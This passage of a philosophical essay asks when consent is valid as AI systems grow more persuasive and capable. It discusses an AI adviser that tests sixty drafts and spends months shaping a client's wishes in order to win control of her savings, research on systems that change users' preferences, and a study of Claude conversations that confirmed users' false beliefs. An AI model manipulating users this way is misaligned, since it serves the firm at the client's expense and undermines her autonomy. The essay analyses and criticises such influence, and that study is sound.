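According to Millum and Bromwich, someone asking for consent must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. Much of what the adviser would have to disclose is already routine in medical research, where volunteers are entitled to know a study's purpose, any conflicts of interest and the alternatives to taking part. The adviser would have to state its aim, which might be to save the client time or to collect signatures for the firm. It would also have to disclose the firm's stake, for instance that the firm earns a fee on every trade and expects to make more trades once it no longer has to ask, and describe the alternatives, such as carrying on as before or granting authority only over trades below £500.

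The adviser's prediction of how the client would answer each version of the request is a harder case. She would probably find it relevant, since learning that her agreement depends on the order of the paragraphs would give her a reason to reread them. But she might not expect to be told, because most clients wouldn't imagine that such a prediction exists. The third condition makes the duty depend on ordinary expectations, which may lag far behind what the asker can do.

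Bromwich and Millum's 2013 definition has no such condition. It treats disclosure as fraudulent if the asker withholds a fact that she knows and has reason to believe would sway the other person. That seems a better rule for askers with unfamiliar powers, and one of their examples supports it. A doctor learns at a conference how often patients confuse research with treatment, then goes on recruiting them exactly as before. Bromwich and Millum think she now fails in her duty, because knowing how people misunderstand gives her a new power over their decisions. An adviser that can predict which sentence the teacher will misread is in the same position.

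It would also have to explain why it chose its wording. An honest explanation might be that it considered sixty drafts and sent this one because it predicted she would agree. Few clients would sign after reading that, which is a strong reason to include it, as with the cancer cells.

The firm might object that its methods are confidential, and Bromwich and Millum do let an asker keep some relevant facts private. If a volunteer refuses to help adulterers, the researcher needn't discuss her marriage with him, but she must make clear that she is withholding something. They are stricter about a researcher who signs a contract for money not to reveal a drug's risks, because she had no right to sign it. A firm that makes its persuasion methods a trade secret is more like the second researcher, since it created the secret for its own profit.

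### Who words the explanation?

Suppose the adviser accepts all this and writes a second message explaining how it chose the first. It could write this message truthfully in many ways too. It could mention the sixty drafts in the opening line or near the end, or say only that it "personalised" the request, and it can predict how she will react to each version. A third message could explain the wording of the second, but the adviser would have to choose the third message's wording as well, so the last message it sends will always be unexplained.

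Bromwich and Millum recognise that someone asking for consent can disclose everything and still control the decision. A researcher does this if she explains a study in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish, or tells a Parkinson's patient about "abnormal reflexive heart rate responses". They recommend plain language, a suitable reading level and a chance to ask questions. These remedies help a listener who can't follow what she hears, but they wouldn't help with the adviser's sixty drafts if each one were already clear.

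The regress would matter less if the choice of wording had less effect at each successive step. The order of the paragraphs may decide how the teacher answers the request, yet have little effect on how she responds to an admission that the adviser searched for something she would accept. If she would give the same answer after any truthful explanation, her answer does not depend on who chose the explanation. An adviser with good forecasts could test this by asking in the wording it considers least likely to succeed. If she agreed, favourable wording could not be the reason. But this approach would also lead her to turn down many proposals that would be good for her, and the most off-putting true description of an arrangement may be as one-sided as the most attractive one.

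A simpler solution is to change how the adviser chooses what to tell a client. It could send every client the same text, written before it knew who would read it, or pick the version that leaves her best able to answer questions about the terms. Under either rule, the adviser would no longer use its forecast of her decision to choose what she reads. She couldn't tell from the message whether the adviser had followed the rule, so someone independent would have to check. Her own judgement is a poor safeguard, since people in the persuasion experiments could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

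### A hundred unlocked phones

Someone who knows everything relevant may still find it hard to refuse. Sommers and Bohns (2019), in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, studied this because American police often rely on people's consent to search them, and courts must decide whether that consent was voluntary. In two laboratory studies, they asked a total of 209 people to unlock their phones and hand them to an experimenter to search while the owners waited in another room. They asked another 194 people whether a reasonable person would agree to this.

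In the first study, 100 of the 103 people asked to hand over their phones did so. *It's Time to Reconsider Consent Searches*, in Criminal Legal News, reports that 86% of observers had expected a reasonable person to refuse. In the second study, 90% complied and 88% of observers expected refusal. The people asked also felt less free to refuse than the observers imagined.

The second study also tested a popular reform, telling people that they had a right to refuse. Being told this didn't significantly reduce compliance or make people feel freer to say no. Sommers and Bohns conclude that people comply for social reasons rather than because they don't know their rights. The study had only 106 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect. Some participants may also have handed over their phones because they trusted the researchers, which would be a good reason. But trust doesn't explain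 why participants felt less free than observers expected.

Observers make similar mistakes elsewhere. Sommers and Bohns cite research in which 68% of people said they would refuse to answer at least one sexually harassing question in a job interview, but nobody refused in a real interview. In a follow-up study, *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024), observers still guessed badly when they could earn a bonus for accuracy. A compliance officer who reads the adviser's conversation with the teacher may therefore overestimate how easy it was for the teacher to refuse.

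In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) doubt that information protects people from the influence of social robots, which use smiles, gaze and hesitation to prompt human reactions. In one experiment they describe, participants knew that they could abandon a dull task at any time, but almost half obeyed a robot that urged them to carry on whenever they tried to stop. Another robot got people to disclose intimate information by first telling them "secrets" of its own. Berzuk and colleagues think that people can become attached to a robot even when they know the facts about it, just as they can to a film character they know doesn't exist.

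More than half of the participants did stop, so many people could resist the robot's influence. People also tend to react more strongly to a robot in the room than to a character on a screen, and the teacher's adviser only sends text. But she has been talking to it for two years and may feel rude refusing it. Berzuk and colleagues draw a useful comparison with bars. Alcohol lowers customers' guard and the bar profits from selling more of it, so the law requires the bar to take steps to keep them safe, beyond the warning on the bottle. By the same reasoning, a firm that profits from its clients' attachment to an adviser would owe them more than a notice that the adviser is a machine.

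### Nine criteria

In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022), the computer scientist Munindar Singh tried to state what an AI agent would have to check before relying on someone's consent. Singh takes three kinds of validity from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Objective validity concerns the facts, subjective validity the person's state of mind, and practical validity the context. Singh divides these into nine criteria. The table applies them to the teacher, assuming that she has signed after reading the most effective of sixty truthful drafts.

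| Kind | Criterion | What it requires | The teacher's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Visibility | An observable act of consent | Met |
| Objective | Free will | No coercion | Met |
| Objective | Truth | True and complete beliefs | Not met: she doesn't know about the drafts |
| Subjective | Capacity | Mental fitness | Met |
| Subjective | Cognition | She believes that she is consenting and intends to | Met |
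| Subjective | Attention | She uses her mental faculties | Depends on how carefully she read |
| Practical | Statutes | Legal conditions such as age | Met |
| Practical | Power | The asker doesn't subjugate her | Disputed |
| Practical | Honesty | The asker doesn't mislead her | Disputed |

Requiring complete beliefs is too strict, because nobody could take part in a drug trial if they had to know everything relevant. Singh's prose summary narrows the criterion to true assumptions about the party receiving consent. That version is more workable, and it still counts against the adviser if the teacher wrongly assumes that the adviser sends everyone the same request. But the summary's wording of the power criterion is too broad. It requires that the person not be under the asker's "power or influence", which, taken literally, would invalidate nearly every agreement with a persuasive adviser.

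Singh admits that an agent can't check some of these criteria with a sensor or by asking the user directly, and he thinks it would need extensive dialogue with the user. That sounds sensible for an ordinary program, but a long conversation about whether the teacher's consent is valid would give her adviser another opportunity to influence her.

### Permission to persuade

If some influence is unavoidable, perhaps the teacher could agree to it in advance. While calm in January, she might tell the adviser to use whatever honest means work best to stop her from selling in a panic. People make similar arrangements with personal trainers. Bromwich and Millum leave room for this, because they say that controlling someone's decision without her permission makes it less voluntary. They also describe Gabriel, an experienced research volunteer who skims a consent form and tells the doctor that he trusts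 her judgement more than his own. The doctor is willing to explain everything, but he isn't interested. They think his consent may be valid. If Gabriel can decline information, the teacher can presumably give up some of her protection against influence.

But Gabriel's doctor is trustworthy and has done nothing to make him less likely to understand. The January agreement needs to begin the same way. If the adviser used its forecasts to get permission to influence her, that permission would result from the influence it was supposed to allow. The adviser should therefore ask in fixed wording that it hasn't adapted to her.

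An agreement reached in this way could cover influence whose purpose she has chosen and whose methods she knows. For example, when markets fall, the adviser might remind her of her own long-term plan at the hour when she is most likely to listen. But permission to talk her out of selling in a panic doesn't allow the adviser to persuade her to grant it standing authority or to broaden the permission.

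She might instead give a general permission to influence her by any method for any purpose. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) raises similar objections about people's consent to the use of their data in AI training. An actor may agree to let a company use recordings of his voice for audiobooks, but a model trained on them could generate the same voice endorsing a politician or giving financial advice. The paper concludes that informed consent becomes impossible because nobody can foresee all these outputs. That goes too far, since people can validly consent to drug trials with unknown risks. But nobody chooses a drug's unknown side effects, whereas a company chooses how to use a voice and could ask the actor again. The adviser could likewise ask the teacher again before trying a method of persuasion that it hadn't described in January.

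Pistilli and Trevelin also point out that withdrawing consent often can't undo its effects. A model keeps what it learned from someone's data, which is difficult to remove without retraining. The teacher can tell the adviser to stop, but she can't unread the articles it has already sent her. Pistilli and Trevelin also describe an "autonomy trap", in which people use their freedom to authorise systems that then shape or restrict their later choices. Those choices include whether to withdraw. The teacher needs a right to revoke her permission, but the right is weak if the adviser can influence whether she wants to use it. A permission that expires after three months protects her better, because she doesn't have to do anything to end it. After a few weeks without trying to influence her, the adviser could ask her to renew it, using the original fixed wording.

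Revocable permission is less useful to people who want protection from their own impulses. A gambler who asks an app to talk him out of betting may cancel the arrangement just when he needs it. The app could make him wait a day before the cancellation takes effect, and he might welcome the delay, since the app could only send him messages during that time. A day's delay would be much harder to justify when the teacher withdraws the standing authority she gave the adviser, because it could keep trading with her savings after she had told it to stop.

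## Does consent count when one side has formed the other's wishes?

An adviser that searches for the right wording is still limited by what its client wants, unless it changes her wishes too. Suppose the retired teacher's adviser spends the spring sending her articles about fretful investors, so that by June she would grant it standing authority however it phrased the request. She would understand the request and stand by her answer after a free week to think. If something is wrong with her consent, it must be in how she came to want this.

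A post on the Blog of the APA describes a hypothetical patient who agrees to risky surgery because his illness would otherwise stop him working. Films, schools and his parents have all taught him that only productive lives are worth anything. The surgeon hasn't lied to him or hurried him, and he means what he says, but we may still feel that his consent is not completely effective.

### Sour grapes

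Philosophers discuss such cases as adaptive preferences, a term that comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, defines the term narrowly. For example, a teenager might study philosophy because she lacks the talent to compose great music. She has an adaptive preference if she comes to rank philosophy above composing merely because composing is out of reach, but not if she would still rather compose.

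Enoch thinks there is usually something irrational about this. It resembles believing that the number of stars is even because somebody will pay you to believe it. But he doesn't think this kind of irrationality weakens consent. If the teenager gives away her instruments because she now prefers philosophy, the person who takes them isn't stealing.

Enoch thinks injustice does weaken consent. His main example is a woman in a strongly patriarchal community who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers this and wholeheartedly endorses the preference. She is fully autonomous under any theory that requires only that people endorse their own wishes, but Enoch thinks her endorsement may only show how deep the oppression goes. He doesn't think the problem is the content of the wish, since a woman under no such pressure might make the same sacrifice out of love.

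On his account, a preference is less than fully autonomous if an injustice against the person shaped it, and consent that rests on it may lack its usual force. The loss is greater when the injustice is more serious or did more to cause the preference. If someone had lied to the young composer about her talent, her gift of the instruments might not be fully valid, even if the recipient knew nothing of the lie. Whether an injustice makes a preference less autonomous also depends on how it caused the preference. A man whose kidnapper locks him in a room with a piano may come to love playing, and that love is still his own.

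Weakened consent doesn't entitle anyone else to decide for the person. The hungry woman still has the last word about what she eats. Enoch calls this sovereignty and values it separately from living by commitments that are truly one's own. He also warns that many people who seem to have adaptive preferences are just picking the best of some bad options, and that taking that option away would wrong them further. They consent to that option over the others, but their consent doesn't excuse whoever made sure the others were worse.

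### Parents and newspapers

One objection to discounting consent when one side has formed the other's wishes is that other people help form everyone's wishes. Parents and schools form children's tastes long before the children can judge those tastes, so if consent failed whenever other people had formed the wish behind it, nobody would have consented to anything.

Enoch agrees that no preference is entirely self-made, and he doesn't think outside causes alone weaken consent. A father who teaches his daughter to love chess does her no injustice, but one who teaches her that girls' opinions don't matter does. On a demanding theory of justice, many ordinary preferences will not be fully autonomous. Enoch accepts this and says it is a worry about politics rather than about his theory.

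This answers the objection, but it makes the teacher's case harder to judge, because we first have to know whether showing her the articles wronged her. If the articles were false, it did. If they were true and merely well chosen, Enoch rules out saying that it wronged her by taking away her control over what she wants. He considers that circular, because the injustice is supposed to explain her loss of autonomy and so can't be that same loss.

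The adviser's breach of its duty to its client could be the independent wrong we need. A firm that she pays for honest advice breaches that duty if it spends the spring making her want its product. A newspaper that prints the same articles owes her no such duty, and it doesn't ask for her savings in June. Parents seldom make such requests of the children whose wishes they have formed, and we become suspicious when they do. If a mother raises her son to believe that he owes her his wages and then asks for them, his consent does little to justify her taking them.

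Enoch allows that people can make such a wish their own, perhaps by learning how an injustice shaped it and endorsing it anyway. If the adviser told the teacher in June exactly what it had been doing since March, and she still wanted to delegate, her consent would be much stronger. But that endorsement must also be autonomous, and it might not be, because she would be learning this from the adviser that had spent three months shaping her wishes.

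### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Engineers face a version of this problem when they build a system to satisfy people's wishes, because they have to decide which wishes count if the system can change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states the problem mathematically, starting from a standard model of decision-making called the Markov decision process. The model consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores every step.

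The standard model scores events with a single reward function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues added a set of "cognitive states", which cover a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. The same person can then score the same event high in one state and low in another.

In their simplest example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob currently scores each showing at −100. But a showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further showings at +100, and he goes back to normal if the system stops showing them. To keep the sums simple, assume that doing nothing always scores 0 and the system runs for three days.

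| Whose wishes do the scoring | Conspiracy theories every day | Nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | +300 | 0 |
| Bob's on each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 |

Bob's earlier wishes count against showing him the conspiracy theories, but his later wishes favour it. Judging each day by his wishes on that day and adding up the results also favours it, because he is annoyed for one day and satisfied for two. Over only two days, the annoyance and satisfaction would cancel out, so in this case a system that plans further ahead has more reason to change him.

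The earlier Bob may seem right in this story, but many of us would side with the later Bob in a different story with the same numbers. This could happen if the system coaxed Bob into morning runs, which he hated on the first day, loved afterwards, and disliked again as soon as the coaxing stopped. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with another story, and conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not be enough to determine which standard is correct. Enoch would ask whether anybody had wronged Bob, which the scores don't show.

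Judging by earlier wishes would hold the adviser to what the teacher wanted in March, but it can also preserve wishes that are bad for the person. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, a system following this standard would have to keep him one, and change him back if he ever stopped believing the theories. Earlier wishes can also call for a change that the person will hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition will push him into a life he can't stand, then keep him there because his former self wanted it.

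Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards in all. The other five are:

| Standard | What it permits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score by the wishes she would have had without the system | Any influence that those wishes favour | Can still make Derek a poet |
| Serve her current wishes, but leave their development exactly as it would have been | Only help that doesn't alter her wishes | Often permits almost nothing |
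| Serve her current wishes one step at a time | Influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait | Ignores later costs |
| Choose one set of wishes as the correct one | Whatever those wishes favour | Somebody has to choose |
| Require every version of her to do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Influence that no version objects to | Often permits nothing at all |

The last is their own proposal. Let *π* be the system's plan, *π₀* the plan of doing nothing, and *θ* any cognitive state that the person could reach. If *EU*(*π*, *θ*) is the total score that the person in state *θ* would expect to give the plan, then the plan is acceptable only if

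*EU*(*π*, *θ*) ≥ *EU*(*π₀*, *θ*) for every *θ*

Among the acceptable plans, the system must then choose one that can't be improved for any version of the person without making it worse for another.

Of the eight, this comes closest to a rule of consent, because it gives each possible self a veto. It protects Bob from the conspiracy theories, but it also rules out the morning run, since the Bob who hates running would object. It also gives a veto to selves that only manipulation could produce, which seems too generous. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if every action would be vetoed, it may be worth asking whether anyone should build the system.

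The examples are deliberately simple and assume that we know what a person wants, how that could change, and what would have happened without the system. The most serious gap for consent is that the model can't directly represent a person's wish about being changed. The teacher might welcome help in worrying less about market falls but object to any attempt to make her trust the firm more. She could permit the first and refuse the second, as in the January agreement about panic selling, but the model would reflect her refusal only through the scores that her various selves gave to the results.

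Carroll and colleagues argue that some existing training methods already resemble the worse standards. A recommender system that learns from clicks serves whatever the user wants at each moment. A chatbot that learns from people's ratings of its finished answers is closer to serving Bob as he is on the third day. They had no data from real users, so they couldn't show how often people approve of influence they would once have rejected.

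### Approval and regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led from Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such influence in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had other Claude models pick out the conversations that might lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

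Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. Users with false beliefs more often came to Claude to confirm something they already suspected, got that confirmation, and built on it than got the belief from Claude in the first place. Other users had Claude write their messages to partners and relatives, and apparently sent them word for word.

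The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, someone seemed to have adopted a false belief, often acting on it, and in 0.018% someone seemed to have acted against their own values. Some people who had sent messages Claude wrote regretted it immediately. One phrase in the study's summaries, which paraphrase users instead of quoting them, is "it wasn't me".

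Sharma and colleagues looked at how users rated such conversations, using a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had given a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs up more often than average, as did those in which people had adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which people had acted against their values, which often contained expressions of regret, got a thumbs up much less often.

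This is suggestive evidence that people approve of influence they later regret, but the study didn't track anyone from approval to regret. It looked at each conversation separately, and each rating covered a whole conversation. People who rate a chatbot may also differ from those who don't. The sorting was fairly rough, since the researchers tested it by counting how often Claude came within one level of a human's rating on a scale with only four levels. Regret is probably undercounted too, because someone who later regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell Claude. The high ratings might also partly show that people like being told what to do, which needn't harm them.

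Developers also don't have to train on raw ratings. They can guide training with a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented prompts designed to elicit risky answers, and selecting responses with it did not change the share of risky answers much.

For consent, the people with false beliefs are the most worrying group, because most of them kept those beliefs and expressed no regret. Regret reveals an influence only if the influence has left intact the beliefs and values by which the person would judge it. If the spring articles work perfectly, the teacher will be delighted in December that she signed, and a satisfaction survey would only record a judgment the articles had already shaped, like Bob's score on the third day. But we can't infer from the Claude study how often this would happen with an adviser like hers,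 since Claude wasn't trying to get anyone's savings and users had asked for most of what it gave them.

### Made to say yes

A rule that binds both sides also applies to what humans do to AI systems, and human influence on those systems goes much further than a spring of articles. Developers use training to shape what a system is disposed to do, and they usually want it to be helpful. If it has wishes at all, developers helped form nearly all of them. When it says it is glad to work for us, we are in roughly the adviser's position in June, because humans helped form the wish it is expressing.

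In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues that there is a moral reason not to create AI systems that want to serve us, if those systems would have moral status, meaning that they mattered for their own sake. He presumes that today's systems don't. He chooses a case that favors the opposing view. His imagined servants are about as intelligent as people and want only to serve. Serving makes them happy and never requires anything immoral, and they are free to leave. They have wanted to serve since they came into existence, so nobody has erased any earlier wishes.

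Even so, Bales thinks the makers have impaired the servants' autonomy, partly because of what the servants want. A servant wants to vacuum only because a human wants a clean room, and a being that always checks what somebody else wants hardly governs itself. He compares the servant to a wife in Thomas Hill's 1973 paper who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he likes, though she, unlike the servant, presumably has some wishes of her own.

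Bales also objects to where the servants' wishes come from. He opposes giving a being wishes chosen for their usefulness to its maker. In a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele, Ann is a hard-working student and Beth is not, until the dean hypnotises Beth and makes her just as industrious. The two now have much the same motives, but only Ann seems to be governing herself. Bales doesn't object to outside causes as such, and he doubts that a god who designed us would have impaired our autonomy merely by doing so.

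A defender of willing servants can reply that the dean overrode wishes Beth already had, whereas the servant had no earlier wishes to override. If its makers had held back, it would never have existed, so they did not deprive it of a freer life. All of us begin with wishes that we didn't choose. Evolution has left most parents with a strong desire to look after their children, and we don't usually think that this makes parents any less free. The servant enjoys its life and the humans get their rooms cleaned, so it is hard to find anyone who is worse off. Bales suggests that the servant's happiness may be a further harm, since happiness is the wrong response to damaged autonomy, but this will persuade only those who already believe that the autonomy is damaged.

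His comparison between kinds of maker is more convincing. He suspects that a maker can choose a being's goals without harming its autonomy if the maker does so for the being's own good and leaves it plenty of freedom in how to pursue them. Parents who love their children also have other interests and can decide what looking after their children involves, whereas Bales's servant cares only about serving.

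Enoch's criterion requires an injustice against the being whose wish it is, but the servant had no wishes or rights before its makers began. Saying that they wronged it merely by impairing its autonomy would be circular again. Under this criterion alone, the servant's consent might count while the hungry woman's would be in doubt. But Enoch says injustice is only one of several things that can make a wish less than fully autonomous, which leaves room for Bales's view without supporting it.

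The standards that compare a person's wishes with what they would have been without the system's influence don't help with an AI system's wishes either. Without training, the system would not exist, so there is nothing to compare its wishes with.

Real systems, unlike Bales's servants, are also made in stages. Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text and then train it further to be helpful. Bales notes that such training might amount to brainwashing if it changed a system's desires, though he sets that problem aside. If a half-trained model had wishes, the later training would put it in Beth's position, and the best argument for willing servants would not apply to it.

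Whether or not we should make such a system, its consent could matter only if it can be wronged, because consent permits what would otherwise be a wrong. Being wronged requires moral status, and many philosophers think consciousness, or at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, is enough for that. The system must also have wishes, and its answer must express them. If it says "gladly" only because training rewarded the word, the answer is no evidence of what it wants.

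For its consent to count, an AI must also be able to refuse for its own sake. The AI servant Bales describes is free to leave but never will, and it would agree to any permissible task we proposed, so its agreement isn't evidence of which tasks are good for it. Today's chatbots turn down some requests, but their developers trained those refusals too, mostly to protect people rather than the chatbot.

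## Does consent from a far weaker mind carry moral weight?

Parents don't need a four-year-old's permission to take her to the dentist. She can say no and mean it, but they decide, because she can't yet judge what happens to neglected teeth. If AI systems become far more capable than any human, someone could argue that the retired teacher is in the same position with her adviser, and that her answers might still be worth hearing but wouldn't settle what should be done.

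Whether this follows depends on whether competence is fixed or relative. If it is a fixed threshold that ordinary adults pass, they may run their own affairs whoever they are dealing with, just as a licensed driver may use the same road as a racing champion. If it is relative, an adult who is competent among her neighbours might not be competent when dealing with a much abler party, or in a world that such a party had built for itself.

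### The farm and the city

The philosopher Daniel Wikler wrote about this question in 1979 and returned to it in a 2009 chapter, *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement*. Hanson (2009), in *Future Incompetence*, quotes the chapter at length. Wikler begins with people who have mild intellectual disabilities. They often don't seem dull to themselves while they live on certain farms, but they do as soon as they move to the city. His argument runs roughly as follows:

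1. Whether people can manage their own lives depends partly on what their surroundings demand of them.
2. The majority arranges those surroundings to suit itself, so some less able people who could have coped elsewhere become incompetent.
3. These people now need protection, and a humane society provides it by taking away some of their rights. It leaves them as much free choice as it can without exposing them or others to serious harm.
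4. Nobody has a natural right to self-determination that rules out every arrangement in which less able people are at a disadvantage.
5. If technology enhanced most people's minds but not everyone's, the enhanced majority would arrange society to suit itself. Today's normal adults would then be like the farmhand who has just arrived in the city.
6. The enhanced majority would therefore be entitled to take away some of our rights for our own good.

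Wikler asks whether the enhanced would be within their rights and answers yes. He also asks whether we should be suspicious of self-appointed guardians, or whether we object only because we would be the ones under their guardianship.

The argument works equally well if the more capable party is a set of AI systems. They wouldn't have to outnumber us, as long as they arranged the choices we face.

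Hanson uses the passage to argue that paternalists who think their superior minds entitle them to run other people's lives should be willing to let far superior minds run theirs. A reader who finds that intolerable may want to reject the argument, but if it has a flaw, the flaw is probably not in step 3. Rejecting that step would mean saying that nobody should ever lose rights because of low ability. But a man with advanced dementia may walk into traffic at night, and it is hard to believe that his family wrongs him by locking the door.

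### A world too complicated to manage

Gentzel argues in *Protecting civil liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but doesn't let cognitively enhanced people do this to cognitively normal ones. A normal person is still competent, even if an enhanced person may choose better.

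Being less clever than somebody else isn't enough to make a person incompetent. If it were, everyone except the cleverest person alive would need a guardian. A chess player, for example, still has the right to choose her own moves when she plays a grandmaster.

Wikler's farmhand has a different problem, though. In the city he has to deal with landlords, timetables and contracts, although he is no further behind its cleverest residents than he was on the farm. Suppose AI systems make everyday life harder for the rest of us in the same way. They trade with each other in financial products whose terms run to thousands of pages and change every hour, and before long, pensions, tax returns and tenancies are all designed for households with an AI system to read them. The teacher is as sharp as ever, but she can no longer do by herself what people her age used to do.

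Gentzel could say that the threshold is a fixed amount of ability, so she still meets it. But we care about the threshold largely because people above it can look after themselves, and she no longer can. If the threshold is instead the ability to manage everyday life, it has risen and she no longer meets it, so liberalism seems to allow somebody to take over.

One liberal reply is that competence concerns particular kinds of decision. Den Hartogh (2015) notes in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* that someone may be competent to decide about her diet but not about managing her estate. A more complicated economy might leave the teacher unable to judge a bond, but it wouldn't make her any worse at deciding who may touch her or whether to visit her nephew. On this view, Wikler's argument wouldn't apply to most of her life.

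Even when she can't cope alone, help may be enough. Many people who can't fill in a tax return hire an accountant without losing any rights. This works well if she can choose her helper and understand roughly what it does for her, but less well if the only available helper is the adviser seeking control of her savings.

She could also object to how the world became so complicated. Wikler is surely right that nobody can veto every arrangement that puts them at a disadvantage, since cities can't stay simple for each new arrival. But she needs only a narrower right, that whoever makes her life unmanageable can't then use this as a reason to manage it for her. Similarly, a landlord who removes a ramp shouldn't then tell a tenant in a wheelchair that she needs to be carried.

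That right won't help if nobody is to blame. Thousands of AI systems could make ordinary life unmanageable without any of them or their owners intending it. Society could then either simplify the world or restrict the people who can't cope with it. Liberals usually think restrictions on liberty need special justification, so they should prefer to simplify where they can. Gentzel's distinction between the enhanced and the normal doesn't by itself give anyone a duty to simplify. Without that duty, the liberal reply protects ordinary adults only until the world becomes too difficult for them.

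### When the stakes rise

Competence may also depend on how dangerous a decision is. In 1990 Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that the more harm a patient's choice is likely to do her, the more ability she needs to make it for herself. The idea is attractive because it lets a confused patient choose his lunch without letting him refuse a life-saving operation. But it would be alarming if a much abler party applied it to us, because a system that foresees more consequences than we do will find dangers in more of our decisions, and each danger it finds will raise the level of ability we need to decide for ourselves.

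Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, object that riskier decisions aren't necessarily harder to make. They imagine a young woman with a mild cognitive impairment who has acute appendicitis. She wants the operation because she correctly thinks it will save her life. Doctors also offer her an extra X-ray to confirm the diagnosis. The X-ray is nearly harmless, but to decide sensibly she would have to weigh a small chance of catching a mistake against a tiny long-term risk of cancer and a charge on her insurance. She can't, and she agrees because it sounds like a good idea. Under a standard that rises with risk, she could count as incompetent to decide about the operation, which she understands, but competent to decide about the X-ray, which she doesn't.

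Another objection is that if refusing an operation is much riskier than accepting it, the standard could find the same patient competent to accept but not to refuse. The philosopher Mark Wicclair thinks this makes no sense, and Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, agree. They describe a severely depressed man who refuses food, fluids and electroconvulsive therapy because he wants to die. He understands his illness and knows that his doctors think they could cure it. If his mood lifted slightly one morning and he agreed to treatment, his doctors would go ahead without questioning his competence. If he changed his mind again an hour later, they would overrule him, although his intellectual abilities had not changed.

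Culver and Gert think the doctors would be right to overrule him, whether or not he is competent, because his decision is seriously irrational: it would kill him and benefit nobody. They would rather doctors admitted that this was their reason than pretended that anyone who makes such a decision must be incompetent.

Den Hartogh accepts part of the objection. If a person has the authority to make a choice, her decision stands whichever option she picks, so nobody can have authority only to give the right answer. But he points out that the task is to choose between particular options, so adding a dangerous one can change the task. Someone may be competent to choose among three treatments but not among those three and a fourth that would probably kill her. He concludes that a standard that rises with risk is really a way of weighing several things, including the likely harm, the person's own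 values, her abilities and the insult of overruling her. He would weigh these openly and give up the threshold.

Weighing a person's ability openly against other considerations is more honest than setting a threshold, and it may work well between a doctor and a patient who are roughly equals. It would protect the teacher less well from an AI system far more capable than she is. A threshold protects even her bad decisions, whereas open weighing makes her ability one consideration among several, and the system could supply most of the estimates being weighed.

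### Two rights that come apart

Bromwich and Millum offer a way to protect people without treating their answers as worthless. They think competence consists of two rights that philosophers have wrongly treated as one: the power to give permission, and a claim against paternalism, under which nobody may overrule a person's decisions for her own good.

Bromwich and Millum think the power to give permission requires only the capacity to value something. Following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, they say that a person values a thing if she believes it is good, tends to have certain emotions about it, feels that those emotions are appropriate, and treats it as giving her reasons to act. A toddler who wants to bang a drum doesn't value drumming in this sense. Someone who can value things can direct her life by her values, and Bromwich and Millum think this is good for her even if she reasons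 poorly.

A claim against paternalism requires more, because it depends on the ability to take responsibility for one's actions. A competent person who refuses help accepts the consequences, and a would-be helper must then normally disregard harms to her. To take responsibility, she must be able to understand her situation, see how it affects her, reason about it and decide.

Bromwich and Millum's main example is Medhi, who has moderate dementia, has given blood for years and is proud of helping people. The donation centre now collects plasma as well, but he can't remember the difference long enough to compare the two. Under a widely used American test of capacity, he couldn't consent even to giving blood, because the test requires him to reason about his options. Bromwich and Millum think his consent is valid and that nobody has a good reason to stop him. Medhi also has leukaemia and could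 join a trial of an experimental drug. However often someone explains the trial, he believes it exists to cure him. Here too he can give permission, but he can't take responsibility for the risk, so someone else ought to help decide whether the trial is good for him.

The theory also explains why English law treats a minor's consent and refusal differently. A girl under sixteen who is mature enough can consent to contraception or an abortion without her parents' knowledge. But if a fourteen-year-old with a ruptured appendix refuses surgery, doctors may operate anyway. This looks inconsistent if competence is a single thing. If Bromwich and Millum are right, the girl has the power to say yes or no in both cases. Nobody has a paternalistic reason to interfere when she agrees to treatment that is good for her, but doctors do have one when she refuses surgery that would save her life, and she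 has no claim against their interference.

Bromwich and Millum argue that adults can't override a child's consent whenever they disagree with it, because they must take into account how much good it does her to make her own decisions. This is their reply to the possible objection that her consent is worth very little if it counts only while the adults approve. An eight-year-old may make the mistake of buying a $10.99 toy that she will be tired of by Friday. But if she arrives with $8,000 from her savings account to buy a gaming system, the shopkeeper shouldn't sell it to her. The sale would be wrong because it takes unfair advantage of her, even though it wouldn't violate her rights, since the money is hers and she agreed.

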